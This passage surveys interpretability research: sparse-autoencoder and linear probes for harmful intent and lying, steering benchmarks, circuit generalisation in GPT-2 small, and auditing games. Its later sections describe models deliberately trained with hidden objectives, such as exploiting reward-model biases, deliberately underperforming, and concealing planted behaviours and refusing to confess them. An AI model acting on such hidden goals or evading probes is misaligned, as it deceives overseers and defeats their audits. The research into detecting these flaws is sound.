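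In 2024, Anthropic reported a slight advantage for SAE probes on a single dataset. Its SAE probe used each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 of their tasks, the share on which SAE probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. Much of this apparent advantage came from using more of the text, since the ordinary probes still used only the last token. When the researchers added a probe that learns which tokens to attend to, the SAE share fell to 8.7%.

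### Harmful intent in disguised requests

In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a narrower trial on a task much closer to what a safety monitor has to do. They trained probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise when a user wants help with something harmful, even when a jailbreak disguises the request. The harmless examples included innocent tasks containing alarming text, such as a request to count the words in a harmful prompt. The training set had 4,046 examples. Another 3,850 examples came from other datasets and used jailbreaks and innocent tasks that were absent from training.

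The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training data and 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. A probe on the single best SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes on about 20 features fitted it well and also handled new examples of the same kind, but they did clearly worse than the linear probe on the unfamiliar data, where the team had expected them to do better. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

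The SAE's features lack some of the relevant information. When the team trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction of each activation instead of on the activation itself, AUROC fell by only 0.002 on familiar test data but by 0.048 on unfamiliar data, or 0.039 with the SAE whose training data included chat.

Smith and colleagues couldn't tell which of several explanations was right. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, in which case even a perfect SAE would do poorly. It may instead be such a combination, but one that current SAEs learn badly or miss. An SAE may also represent misleading patterns as cleanly as real ones, in which case a sparse probe would not favor the real ones. Partly because of this result, the team made SAE research a lower priority.

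### Why labels favour a trained probe

A single SAE feature computes ReLU(e·h + c). Apart from the ReLU, this is a linear probe whose weights were learned without labels. *Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) accordingly treats an SAE as a set of linear probes without known labels. An ordinary probe is trained on labels and can use any direction in activation space, including e. Given enough good labels, it would be surprising if it detected the concept less accurately than the SAE feature.

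The SAE probe's possible advantage is that it has fewer options, which should help when labels are few or misleading. But this works only if the concept lines up with a handful of features. Suppose a concept's direction is an equal mixture of m features at right angles to each other. Its cosine similarity with each is then

1/√m

which is 0.71 for two features but only 0.2 for 25. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* reports a case like this. In *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a probe on the small model Gemma 3 1B could predict whether a prompt came from a test or from real use, but no SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.20 with the probe's direction. The closest features responded to things like digits, capital letters and fragments of Unicode. Someone who looked for "the evaluation feature" in that SAE would not have found one, although the information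 was there.

Ordinary probes may not need many labels either, which would reduce the SAE's supposed advantage. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) compares linear, SAE and other probes and reaches the conclusion in its title.

### Probes for deception

Labelling deception correctly is harder than training the probe, because a false answer may be a mistake rather than a lie. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses transcripts from the Liars' Bench collection, in which a user asks whether a statement is true and a separate instruction tells the model either to answer truthfully or to deceive. A reply counts as a lie if the model was told to deceive and misjudges a statement that it judges correctly without that instruction. For example, a model lies if it calls "Canberra is the capital of Australia" false when told to deceive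 but true otherwise.

A probe trained on such data may learn to recognise the instruction instead of the lie, so the study also scores each probe on other kinds of lie from the same collection. Role-play is another difficulty because a character in a story can say something false without the model deceiving anyone. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) identifies role-play and spurious correlations as sources of failure. *Did you lie?* (2026) addresses the problem of labelling lies by using model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to have a known flaw. It verifies what these models believe before testing detectors on them.

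Kantamneni and colleagues cite work in which probes detected "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to hide bad behaviour until a trigger appeared. But a probe that detects one kind of deception may miss another, and *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for detectors aimed at particular kinds. Smith and colleagues report that the safety organisation Apollo Research found linear probes better than SAE probes at detecting deceptive behaviour.

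### Detectors on unfamiliar data

Probes usually fall short of the near-perfect score on harmful intent when the data change. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tested classifiers for malicious prompts on datasets held out of training. Linear probes on Llama 3.1 8B averaged about 82% accuracy, but results varied widely by dataset and token position. On the harmful requests in HarmBench, a probe at the last token of the user's message got 43% right, and a probe at the last token before the model's reply got 65%. On another dataset, LLMail, the user-message position got 71% and the pre-reply position got 29%. Choosing the better position for a new dataset would therefore require labels from that dataset. SAE features also picked up dataset-specific shortcuts.

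These accuracies aren't directly comparable with DeepMind's AUROC, because accuracy depends on the threshold for raising an alarm and AUROC doesn't. A probe can rank new examples well and still raise too many alarms. DeepMind's team had also removed formatting differences between its harmful and harmless examples, which a probe could otherwise have learned.

Kantamneni and colleagues tested probes on eight tasks after altering the data, for instance by translating the text or replacing historical figures with cartoon characters. Logistic regression generally performed better than the SAE probe. In a task to detect the phrase "living room", an SAE feature labelled as responding to mentions of living rooms scored 0.99 on English text but 0.64 on French. The researchers then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the feature responded most strongly to English and not at all to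 French. Its label was correct for the examples it was based on but did not mention this dependence on language. The SAE did allow the researchers to see exactly why the detector failed, which is harder with an ordinary probe.

Two other studies got different results when they tested ordinary probes on new data. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a standard probe trained on one set of mathematics problems scored only 0.63 on another set, using the same model. A probe that used fixed anchor examples as reference points scored 0.753, although the two types were about equal on a different kind of task. *Legible Failures* (2026) fitted a probe once to detect when a model had mixed up which details in a prompt belonged together. Without refitting, the probe remained more informative than the model's own confidence on all six models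 tested when the vocabulary, filler text and amount of interfering material changed.

Detectors may handle new combinations of concepts less well than new wording. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) tested linear probes and SAEs on artificial data, and both failed when concepts that had never appeared together in training were combined. Superposition, in which different concepts share the same dimensions, helps explain this, because a linear rule that separates the mixtures seen in training can fail on others. The paper proposes sparse coding as a remedy, which infers the active features separately for each activation. The failure matters for safety because a dangerous request may combine familiar elements in an unfamiliar way.

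Google found that long documents and conversations with many turns also cause trouble for the probes it built for its Gemini models (*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, 2026). More generally, detectors that read activations can fail when someone optimises against them.

A detector that still works when the data changes may not be useful for steering, because what it detects may have little influence on the output. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) studied an SAE feature that indicated whether a particular name played a certain role in a sentence. On reworded prompts, the feature still detected this perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, but removing it had less effect on the model's answer than it had with the original prompts.

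### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared methods on both detection and steering. It used 500 concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma 2 2B and two in Gemma 2 9B. The concepts came from a public list of labels for SAE features, which should have favoured SAEs. A language model wrote the training data, 144 examples per concept. The test data for detection included deliberately confusing examples that used a word related to the concept in a different sense.

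For steering, the model had to answer ordinary instructions while working in the concept. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on whether the concept appeared (C), whether the answer followed the instruction (I) and whether it was fluent (F). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

and it is 0 if any rating is 0. Repeating "bridge bridge bridge" therefore earns nothing, however strongly it expresses the concept. Each steering method could try 14 strengths on half of the instructions, and the score came from the other half.

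| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Fine-tuning with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature, chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature, chosen with training data | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Word counts | 0.914 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.426 | – |

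LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute because it trains only a small set of added weights. AxBench introduced ReFT-r1, which learns one direction for both detecting and steering a concept.

Asking the model to include the concept worked best, especially on the larger model, where prompting scored about 1.07. Jørgensen and Hansen rightly object that this baseline is a little unfair because developers train such models to follow instructions, but someone who only wants to control a model has no reason to avoid prompting. Among methods that add a direction to activations, the difference of means beat the SAE features at every layer.

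Choosing SAE features with training data instead of by their labels raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, so a suitable feature often existed but the label pointed to the wrong one. Wu, Arora and colleagues acknowledge that poor labels explain at least part of the SAEs' poor result. Their detection test is also rather shallow. A classifier that used only word counts from the text, and nothing from inside the model, scored 0.914, so the test can't show much about which method best detects a model's more abstract concepts.

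The linear probe was among the best detectors and among the worst at steering. A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose one number in the activation is the concept's strength plus some noise, and a second number is the noise alone:

h₁ = s + n,  h₂ = n

The ideal detector subtracts h₂ from h₁, so its weights are (1, −1). But increasing the concept changes only h₁, so steering along (1, −1) also makes a change to h₂ that is unrelated to the concept. If the noise has the same average in both groups, the difference of means is (1, 0), which is the right direction for steering. A probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence of whether its direction will control the model.

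### Better choices of feature

Several groups replied that AxBench had steered with the wrong SAE features. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) distinguishes features that respond to particular words in the input from features that raise the probability of particular words in the output. Few features do both strongly. Amplifying a feature that responds to "primary" made the model break down and repeat "school", while amplifying one that promotes "hair" produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

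They measure this with an output score. They amplify the feature during one run on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and check how much the probability of its associated words rises. On Gemma 2 9B, keeping only features with a high output score raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20, and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. LoRA had scored 0.602 and 0.580 at these layers.

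Arad and colleagues call this a two- to threefold improvement, but they are comparing it with AxBench's published SAE scores. Their own scores were already well above those before filtering, perhaps because they drew different instructions. The filter also removes concepts that have no good steering feature, while the averages for LoRA and prompting cover all concepts. SAEs can steer some concepts well, but these results don't show that they match LoRA on a concept a user picks.

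A later test casts some doubt on the output score too. In *From Input to Output* (2026), a language model chose features using descriptions of what activates them and how they affect the output. On Gemma 2 2B, averaged over stricter and looser filters, this selection did 30.5% better than the output score and 23.2% better than no filter. This implies that the output score did slightly worse than no filter.

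Jørgensen and Hansen matched features to the topic tags that users put on posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, and tuned the steering strength separately for each feature. On several sites, SAE steering scored close to LoRA's published result but below prompting. Again, the concepts differed from those in AxBench. The procedure kept only the 50 best matches between features and tags, and prompting also scored higher on these tags than on AxBench's concepts, possibly because the tags are simpler. The procedure also needs labelled data, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary. Similarly, *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) improves the choice of features by looking for ones that resemble a trained probe's direction.

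The case for mechanistic tools would be stronger if the features people understand best were also the best for control, but *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) found only a weak correlation. The researchers trained 90 SAEs on three models and ranked them by how well a language model could describe their features and by how well they steered. The rank correlation was 0.298, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. They then selected features by how much amplifying each one changed the model's confidence in its next token, which improved steering by about half compared with selecting by output score. Among these features, the correlation disappeared.

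Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (May 2026), a set of preliminary notes, uses connections between features, which are closer to a circuit, to explain why suppressing two similar features has different effects. Both features respond to green things and promote words for green. When a model answers that grass is green, suppressing the second feature changes the answer to "Red", while suppressing the first has no effect. The first connects to later features for writing colour codes, and the second connects to later features for naming colours, including one for saying "green". When the researchers asked for the colour code of green instead, suppressing the first feature did change the answer.

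To see whether this generalises, they assembled ten groups of three to five similar-looking features, only one of which would steer the model on a given prompt. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked the features in each group. A score of 0 means it always put the one that steers first, and random ranking would average 0.5.

| Information about each feature | Score (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Texts that activate it | 0.457 |
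| Those texts and the words it promotes | 0.446 |
| Those texts and its connections to later features | 0.381 |
| All three | 0.355 |

Connections helped more than promoted words did, but the ranking was far from reliable even when all the information was used. With five candidates, a researcher could also steer with each one and observe the effect. The method would be more valuable where there are too many candidates to try, or where nobody knows which prompt would reveal the effect.

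### Circuits and unknown concepts

Anthropic's small experiment is the only one of these trials that used the connections between features. In the others, an SAE supplied inputs to a classifier or directions for steering, and nobody had to explain how the model worked out that a request was harmful. The scoring did not test the main argument for circuits, which is that they can predict behaviour on inputs nobody has tried, so a poor result for SAE probes can't refute it.

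The results still matter for circuit research, because attribution graphs use the same kind of features. If an SAE's features leave out part of a model's representation of harmful intent, a graph built from them will leave it out too. In their forum post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni and Engels accept that some future form of SAE might be useful where current ones are not, and consider it reasonable to keep working towards that.

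Supporters of SAEs also reply that these trials test SAEs on the wrong task. In *Position*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine-learning conference, Peng, Movva and colleagues argue that SAEs may be worse for acting on known concepts but are especially powerful for discovering unknown ones. They say this distinction separates the negative results from the positive ones.

The detection trials contain some evidence for the reply. While preparing their data, Smith and colleagues noticed that one of the best SAE features for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They fixed this before training any of the probes in the comparison, so an SAE contributed to the linear probe's excellent score. They doubted they would have noticed the problem using only linear probes, unless they had read through the data.

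Kantamneni and colleagues reported similar findings. One feature that separated human writing from ChatGPT's responded mainly to punctuation, because the ChatGPT texts in the dataset more often ended with a full stop. Another feature seemed to conflict with the labels in CoLA, a collection of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. Many of the disputed sentences were in fact ungrammatical, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single feature was more accurate than logistic regression, which had been trained on the faulty labels.

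But the researchers could reproduce both discoveries with ordinary probes. Logistic regression flagged many of the same bad CoLA labels. When they ran the probe for ChatGPT's writing over a large collection of other text, it responded most strongly to punctuation. In each case they had already found the problem with an SAE and knew what to look for, so the comparison doesn't show that the probe alone would have led them to it. All of these finds were also dataset faults, which are easier to confirm than an unwanted goal inside a model.

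## Tests of whether a circuit holds on new inputs and in other models

To test whether a circuit found on one set of prompts predicts behaviour on new inputs, researchers try it on other prompts or in other models. They have done this most often with a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model with 12 layers of 12 attention heads each.

### The standard example

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes prompts like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer, "Mary", is the indirect object, so the task is called indirect object identification (IOI). The prompts came from 15 templates filled with random names, places and objects. The model gave the right name a higher probability than the other name 99.3% of the time. The average logit difference between the two names was 3.56, or odds of about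 35 to 1.

The proposed algorithm finds the names in the sentence, drops any that appears twice, and outputs the one that is left. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output to find the heads responsible. They used path patching, a form of activation patching that changes what one part of the model sends to another while leaving its other effects alone. They found 26 heads in seven groups.

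| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | Copy information about the first "John" to the word after it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and record its position |
| Induction | 4 | Record the same thing by way of the previous-token heads |
| S-inhibition | 4 | Carry this to the end of the sentence and steer the name movers away from "John" |
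| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the copying if the name movers are removed |

To score the circuit, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over sentences containing three unrelated names. This removes information about which name is repeated but keeps the information that a name should come next. Let F be the average logit difference, M the full model and C the circuit alone. The circuit had to meet three criteria.

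- Faithfulness: F(C) should be close to F(M). It was 3.10 against 3.56, or 87%.
- Completeness: F(C \ K) should be close to F(M \ K) for every set K of heads in the circuit, where "\ K" means that those heads are removed. If a model has two copies of a mechanism, a circuit with only one copy can be faithful, but removing that copy from both leaves the circuit with nothing and the model still working.
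- Minimality: for every head there should be some set of other heads whose removal makes that head matter. All of them passed, though some accounted for only about 1% of the original score.

The circuit did poorly on completeness. Its 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so the researchers could test only a sample. Removing random sets or whole groups of heads produced small differences between the circuit's score and the model's. But a search that picked heads one at a time to maximize the difference reached 3.09, nearly the model's whole score, and the researchers usually couldn't make sense of the sets it found. A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the model's score, but removing even random sets of heads showed that it was incomplete. Faithfulness alone is therefore weak evidence that a circuit contains everything the model uses.

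Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict when GPT-2 small would fail. If the model works by detecting which name is repeated, it should make more mistakes on sentences that repeat both names. It gave the wrong name the higher probability on 23% of these sentences, compared with 0.7% of ordinary prompts and 0.4% of control prompts with an extra "John". This is the kind of prediction that advocates of circuits have in mind, although Wang and colleagues accept that someone could have thought of such sentences without the circuit.

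### New prompts

The algorithm, taken literally, should do worse than that, because dropping every repeated name leaves no answer. Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) followed this up in *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* with prompts that insert a short sentence, such as "Mary was happy", before John hands over the drink, and with a longer version that mentions Mary three times.

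| Prompt | Logit difference, full model | Logit difference, circuit alone | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| Mary twice | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| Mary three times | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

On the new prompts, which repeat Mary as well as John, the circuit does better than the model it is supposed to explain because of how the test isolates it. The test disables every path into the duplicate-token heads except the one from the second "John", since only that path mattered on the original prompts. The isolated circuit can therefore detect only that John is repeated, which automatically leads to the right answer. In the full model, the same heads also detect the repeated Mary.

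When Nainani and colleagues searched for circuits again on the new prompts, they found the same 26 heads, with 10 or 20 extra connections from the repeated Marys. They conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, which is fair if the claim is only about which components it contains. But the three-step algorithm gave no answer where the model favoured the right name by about 89% to 11%, and the isolated circuit kept succeeding where the model got worse, so neither would have predicted GPT-2 small's behaviour.

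A model may not handle even the original prompts all in the same way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt and grouped similar ones. In GPT-2 small, the circuits split cleanly by which name comes first. When the correct name comes second, four heads mark it with a signal that a language model described as "second item in a parallel pair", and one of the name movers responds to that signal. When the correct name comes first, the same name mover relies on more general cues about sentence structure. In Pythia-160M, a model of similar size, the circuits group by wording instead. The descriptions are only suggestive, but the result means two circuits can share their heads and still identify the answer differently.

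Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) ran the broadest test of this kind in *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*. They wrote variants of four tasks, found a circuit for each variant in up to three models, and checked whether it stayed faithful on the other variants. Circuits transferred in both directions for 43 of the 136 pairs of variants, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One task gives a list such as "The key is in box D, the rose is in box C" and asks what a particular box contains. In Qwen2.5-7B, a circuit found on questions about the first item scored 0.93 on those questions but 0.27 on questions about the eighth. By contrast, circuits for continuing a repeated sequence transferred in both directions for all nine pairs.

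Rai and colleagues also mixed two unrelated tasks, addition and the boxes, in one dataset for Llama 3.1 8B. The standard method found a single circuit with a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes, at least as good as the circuits found on each task separately. But the circuit found on addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes. So a high score doesn't show that a circuit is one mechanism, and a researcher who averages over a varied dataset may be describing several. They propose grouping prompts by which connections matter before looking for circuits, and treating the groups as hypotheses.

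### New ways of scoring

The 87% for the original circuit also depends on how the researchers removed the other parts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) varied whether they removed whole heads or single connections, whether they substituted averages or values from another prompt, and whether they did this at every word or only where the circuit's definition called for it. The scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. Removing connections at specified words, the method that best fits the original hypothesis, gave a median well over 100%.

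The order of averaging also affects the faithfulness score. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. Dividing the averages gives a faithfulness of 100%, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on either prompt. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 200%, gives 137.5%. Miller and colleagues found in the real data that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) looked for the worst cases among a million pairs of inputs and found that the gap between circuit and model varied considerably with the object and place named in the sentence, which have no role in the three-step algorithm.

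Some of this disagreement is about what the task is. In the Tracr network that computes the fraction of x's so far, one connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its value with one from another input changes nothing, which suggests the connection is outside the circuit, but replacing it with zero destroys the position information, which suggests it is inside. Similarly, in GPT-2 small, substituting zeros would include whatever signals that a name should come next in the circuit, while substituting averages leaves it out. Miller and colleagues conclude that a set of prompts defines a circuit only when the method of removal is also specified. A published circuit therefore describes a particular dataset and procedure, and further tests are needed to show that it describes a behaviour.

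### Simplified models that fail on unfamiliar data

Researchers usually simplify activations before interpreting them, for example by keeping only the few directions along which they vary most. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether the simplified model still behaves like the original. They trained two-layer transformers on strings of balanced brackets, with 20 kinds of bracket nested up to 10 deep, and then simplified the vectors that determine where the second layer attends.

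With only four dimensions left, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on familiar bracket patterns. On new patterns, the original was almost perfect, but the simplified model often made different predictions. Another simplification made each position attend only to its highest-scoring match. This version matched the original except on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone studying these simplified models would have underestimated the original's ability to generalize from the first and overestimated it from the second.

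One likely reason is that a direction that varies little on familiar data can still matter on unfamiliar data. Friedman and colleagues found similar gaps in four-layer models trained on Java code and tested on JavaScript, PHP and Go. The largest gap came from simplifying a head that seemed to copy words from earlier in the code, which cut agreement on repeated words to 75% in Java and as low as 61% in the other languages. More deeply nested Java produced no clear gap, perhaps because real code contains other clues to the right bracket. The models were small, and the researchers simplified one component at a time, whereas a circuit simplifies many at once.

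### Pathways the model does not normally use

An intervention can change the output in the expected way and still mislead. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show this with a network that copies its input x:

h₁ = x,  h₂ = 0,  h₃ = x,  y = 2h₂ + h₃

The output does not depend on h₁. It does depend on h₂, but h₂ is always 0, so x affects the output only through h₃. If we run the network on x = 1 and patch in both h₁ and h₂ from a run on x = 5, the hidden values become (5, 0, 1) and the output is still 1. But patching only along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ gives (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 5. That direction appears to store x, although the patch works only by activating h₂, which is inactive in normal use.

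Makelov and colleagues found something similar in GPT-2 small, where they trained a direction in an MLP layer to carry the position of the repeated name. Patching that direction cut the logit difference by 46.7%, while patching the entire layer raised it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that cannot affect the layer's output, patching it cut the logit difference by only 13.5%. A direction in the residual stream lost much less of its effect under the same check, falling from a 140.7% cut to 127.5%. A cut above 100% means that the other name gets the higher logit on average.

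Wu, Geiger and colleagues, who had developed the method of finding such directions, reject the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They show that h₃, which does carry the signal in the small network, fails the same check, because removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves only a fifth of its effect. They also count the suspicious direction in GPT-2 small as a failure to find anything, because it flipped the model's answer in just 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure, the shift in logit difference, by arguing that several components share this signal, so three that each shift the difference by half would together reliably change the answer.

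The reply shows that the check can't define a false result, since it rejects a good one. The reply is less successful at explaining why patching one direction in the layer works when patching the whole layer doesn't. The layer may hold two signals that normally cancel, but Makelov and colleagues think it implausible that so many layers would. Either way, the patch shows what happens when one direction changes and the rest of the layer stays fixed. If that never occurs in a normal run, the result is no basis for predicting how the model will handle a new prompt.

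### Other sizes, training stages and languages

Companies often keep training a model after researchers have studied it, so a circuit also needs to hold after the weights change. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) tracked the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Individual attention heads gained and lost functions, sometimes late in training, but the algorithm for the task with two names stayed the same. That algorithm was also similar across model sizes, though the circuits in larger models had more parts.

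This is the opposite of the result for new prompts, where the heads carried over but the stated algorithm didn't. A safety monitor that tracks particular heads could therefore stop working after further training, even if the model still solves the task the same way.

The match is weaker across model families. GPT-2 small has negative name movers that lower the score of the right name, whereas similar heads in Pythia help by lowering the score of the repeated name. The evidence is mixed within the GPT-2 family. Wang and colleagues took a first look at GPT-2 medium and saw signs of more complicated behaviour than in the small model, but Sun and Toneva cite later work by Merullo and colleagues that found the same circuit in both.

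Franco and colleagues compared the circuits that one model, mGPT, uses for the same task in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese. The model reused heads across languages, but some of the signals passing between them were specific to each language. More closely related languages had more similar circuits, though four languages give only six pairs to compare.

There is less evidence on fine-tuning, which Tigges and colleagues did not study. They cite *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, in which Prakash and colleagues found that fine-tuning models with 7 billion parameters enhanced the existing mechanism for one task, tracking entities in a text. This is encouraging for ordinary fine-tuning, but a result on one task is weak evidence that a circuit will survive training meant to change the behaviour it explains.

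### Models with sparse weights

Another approach is to train models whose circuits are easier to isolate. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao and colleagues (2025) forced most of a transformer's weights to be zero during training, so that each part connected to few others. For simple tasks, the resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar training loss. The circuits could perform the tasks on their own, and deleting them from the full network severely damaged performance.

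A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), examines whether single weights can be explained on their own. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in sparse models passed its tests, far more than in dense models, where one weight can take part in many circuits and do something different in each.

When a circuit is small, researchers can check more of the connections that an incomplete explanation would miss. But small size is not evidence that the circuit will hold on new prompts, and a sparse model is not the model people use. To connect the sparse model to an existing dense one, Gao and colleagues train "bridges", linear maps that translate between the two models' activations. Researchers who use a bridge to apply an explanation to the dense model would still need to test it there.

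### What a circuit has to predict

Before claiming that a circuit predicts behaviour beyond its original inputs, a researcher should fix the circuit, the ablation method and the score, and then forecast the full model's answer to each new prompt, including the wrong answers. Some of the prompts should be ones where the circuit account implies that the model will fail. The researcher also has to show that the prompts share a mechanism and that any pathway found by patching carries the signal in normal runs. The forecasts should be more accurate than those of someone using information that is easier to obtain.

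In *Shared circuits predict whether LLMs generalize across formats in arithmetic reasoning*, De Varda, Pandey and colleagues (2026) studied 13 models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In each model, they located the 1% of MLP units with the most influence on sums written in digits, then measured how much those units contributed when the same sums were written in words. The median model got 87.4% of the sums right in digits, 36.4% in English words, 17.9% in Spanish and 6.8% in Italian. The answer was almost always wrong when the units contributed little, and more likely but far from certain to be right when they contributed a lot, so the method predicts failure better than success.

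De Varda and colleagues compared this measure in Llama 3.1 8B with two probes and with the entropy of the model's output. The probes were trained on sums in digits to predict correct answers. Entropy is high when the model spreads its probability over many next tokens. The figures are shares of the variation in whether answers were correct.

| Predictor | English | Spanish | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
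| Contribution of the circuit's units | 11.0% | 5.3% | 6.0% |
| Output entropy | 11.9% | 20.4% | 11.1% |

The circuit did at least as well as both probes in every language and needed no labelled answers. It also added information that entropy lacked. But entropy, which can be calculated from the output probabilities alone, was about as good as the circuit in English and clearly better in Spanish and Italian. De Varda and colleagues don't know what their units compute. They can tell that two formats use the same units, but they can't yet explain why that should lead to a right answer or when it wouldn't.

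## Contests to find a planted hidden behaviour

An auditor examining a new model usually doesn't know what is wrong with it, or whether anything is. The auditing game that Hubinger described in 2019 imitates this, and by 2025 researchers were playing it with language models. One team trains a model to have a hidden flaw, then people or AI agents try to find it. Researchers can measure how much each tool helps by varying which tools the investigators have.

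### The first auditing game

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known contest, in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had a hidden objective of getting high scores from its reward model, a second network trained to predict how people would rate an answer. Developers use these scores to train the language model, so if the reward model makes systematic mistakes, the language model can learn to exploit them.

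*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reuses this model and describes its training. In the first stage, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 learned from invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study that listed 52 preferences shared by all reward models. Some were harmless, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes, and others were harmful, such as a dislike of advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of the preferences and to conceal this. Auditors had to find the single motive behind all the odd habits, so noticing one of them, such as the liking for chocolate, was not enough.

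Three of the four human teams found the planted behaviour, as Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues note in *AuditBench* (2026). People can play such a game only once, since afterwards they know the answer, so Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* replaced them with AI agents. A single agent won 13% of the time and often fixated on an early idea. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised this to 42%. Winning depended mainly on interpretability tools and a search engine for the training data. These rates may be somewhat inflated, because Anthropic used the same game to develop the agents.

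These wins are weaker evidence for SAEs than they seem. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the agents could win with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, including the invented documents, but failed when the SAE's training data left those documents out. The SAE may therefore have been an indirect way of searching the training data for text that revealed the planted behaviour. An auditor who has the documents can search them directly, and a naturally occurring flaw may not come from any particular documents.

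Another game gives some support to examining models' internals. Taylor and colleagues (2025) studied models that deliberately do badly on tests of their abilities, and Sheshadri and colleagues report that black-box access was not enough to identify these models.

### AuditBench

A result from one model may depend on the particular flaw or on how researchers planted it. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore built 56 models, all versions of Llama 3.3 70B playing a fictional assistant called PRISM-4. Each has one of 14 behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear often, while others appear only in certain settings, such as a bias towards Russia's interests in policy discussions or a habit of giving Anthropic's researchers only positive feedback.

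The researchers trained half of the models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrate the planted behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained the other half on 40,000 invented documents that describe PRISM-4 behaving this way. Many of these models confessed when asked, so the researchers trained them further not to. The milder method used examples of replies with the confession removed. The harsher method, called KTO, also penalised confessions. Combining fourteen behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them produced 56 models.

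The investigator was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could always chat with the target model, and in 12 of the 13 configurations it had one extra tool. After 25,000 tokens of work it listed ten guesses, and it won if any of them was right. It made 16 attempts on each model in each configuration.

| Added to ordinary chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Text completion, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
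| Sampling the user's next message, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Nothing | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, with the agent's own prompts | 34.5–35.0% |
| Records of automated test conversations | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

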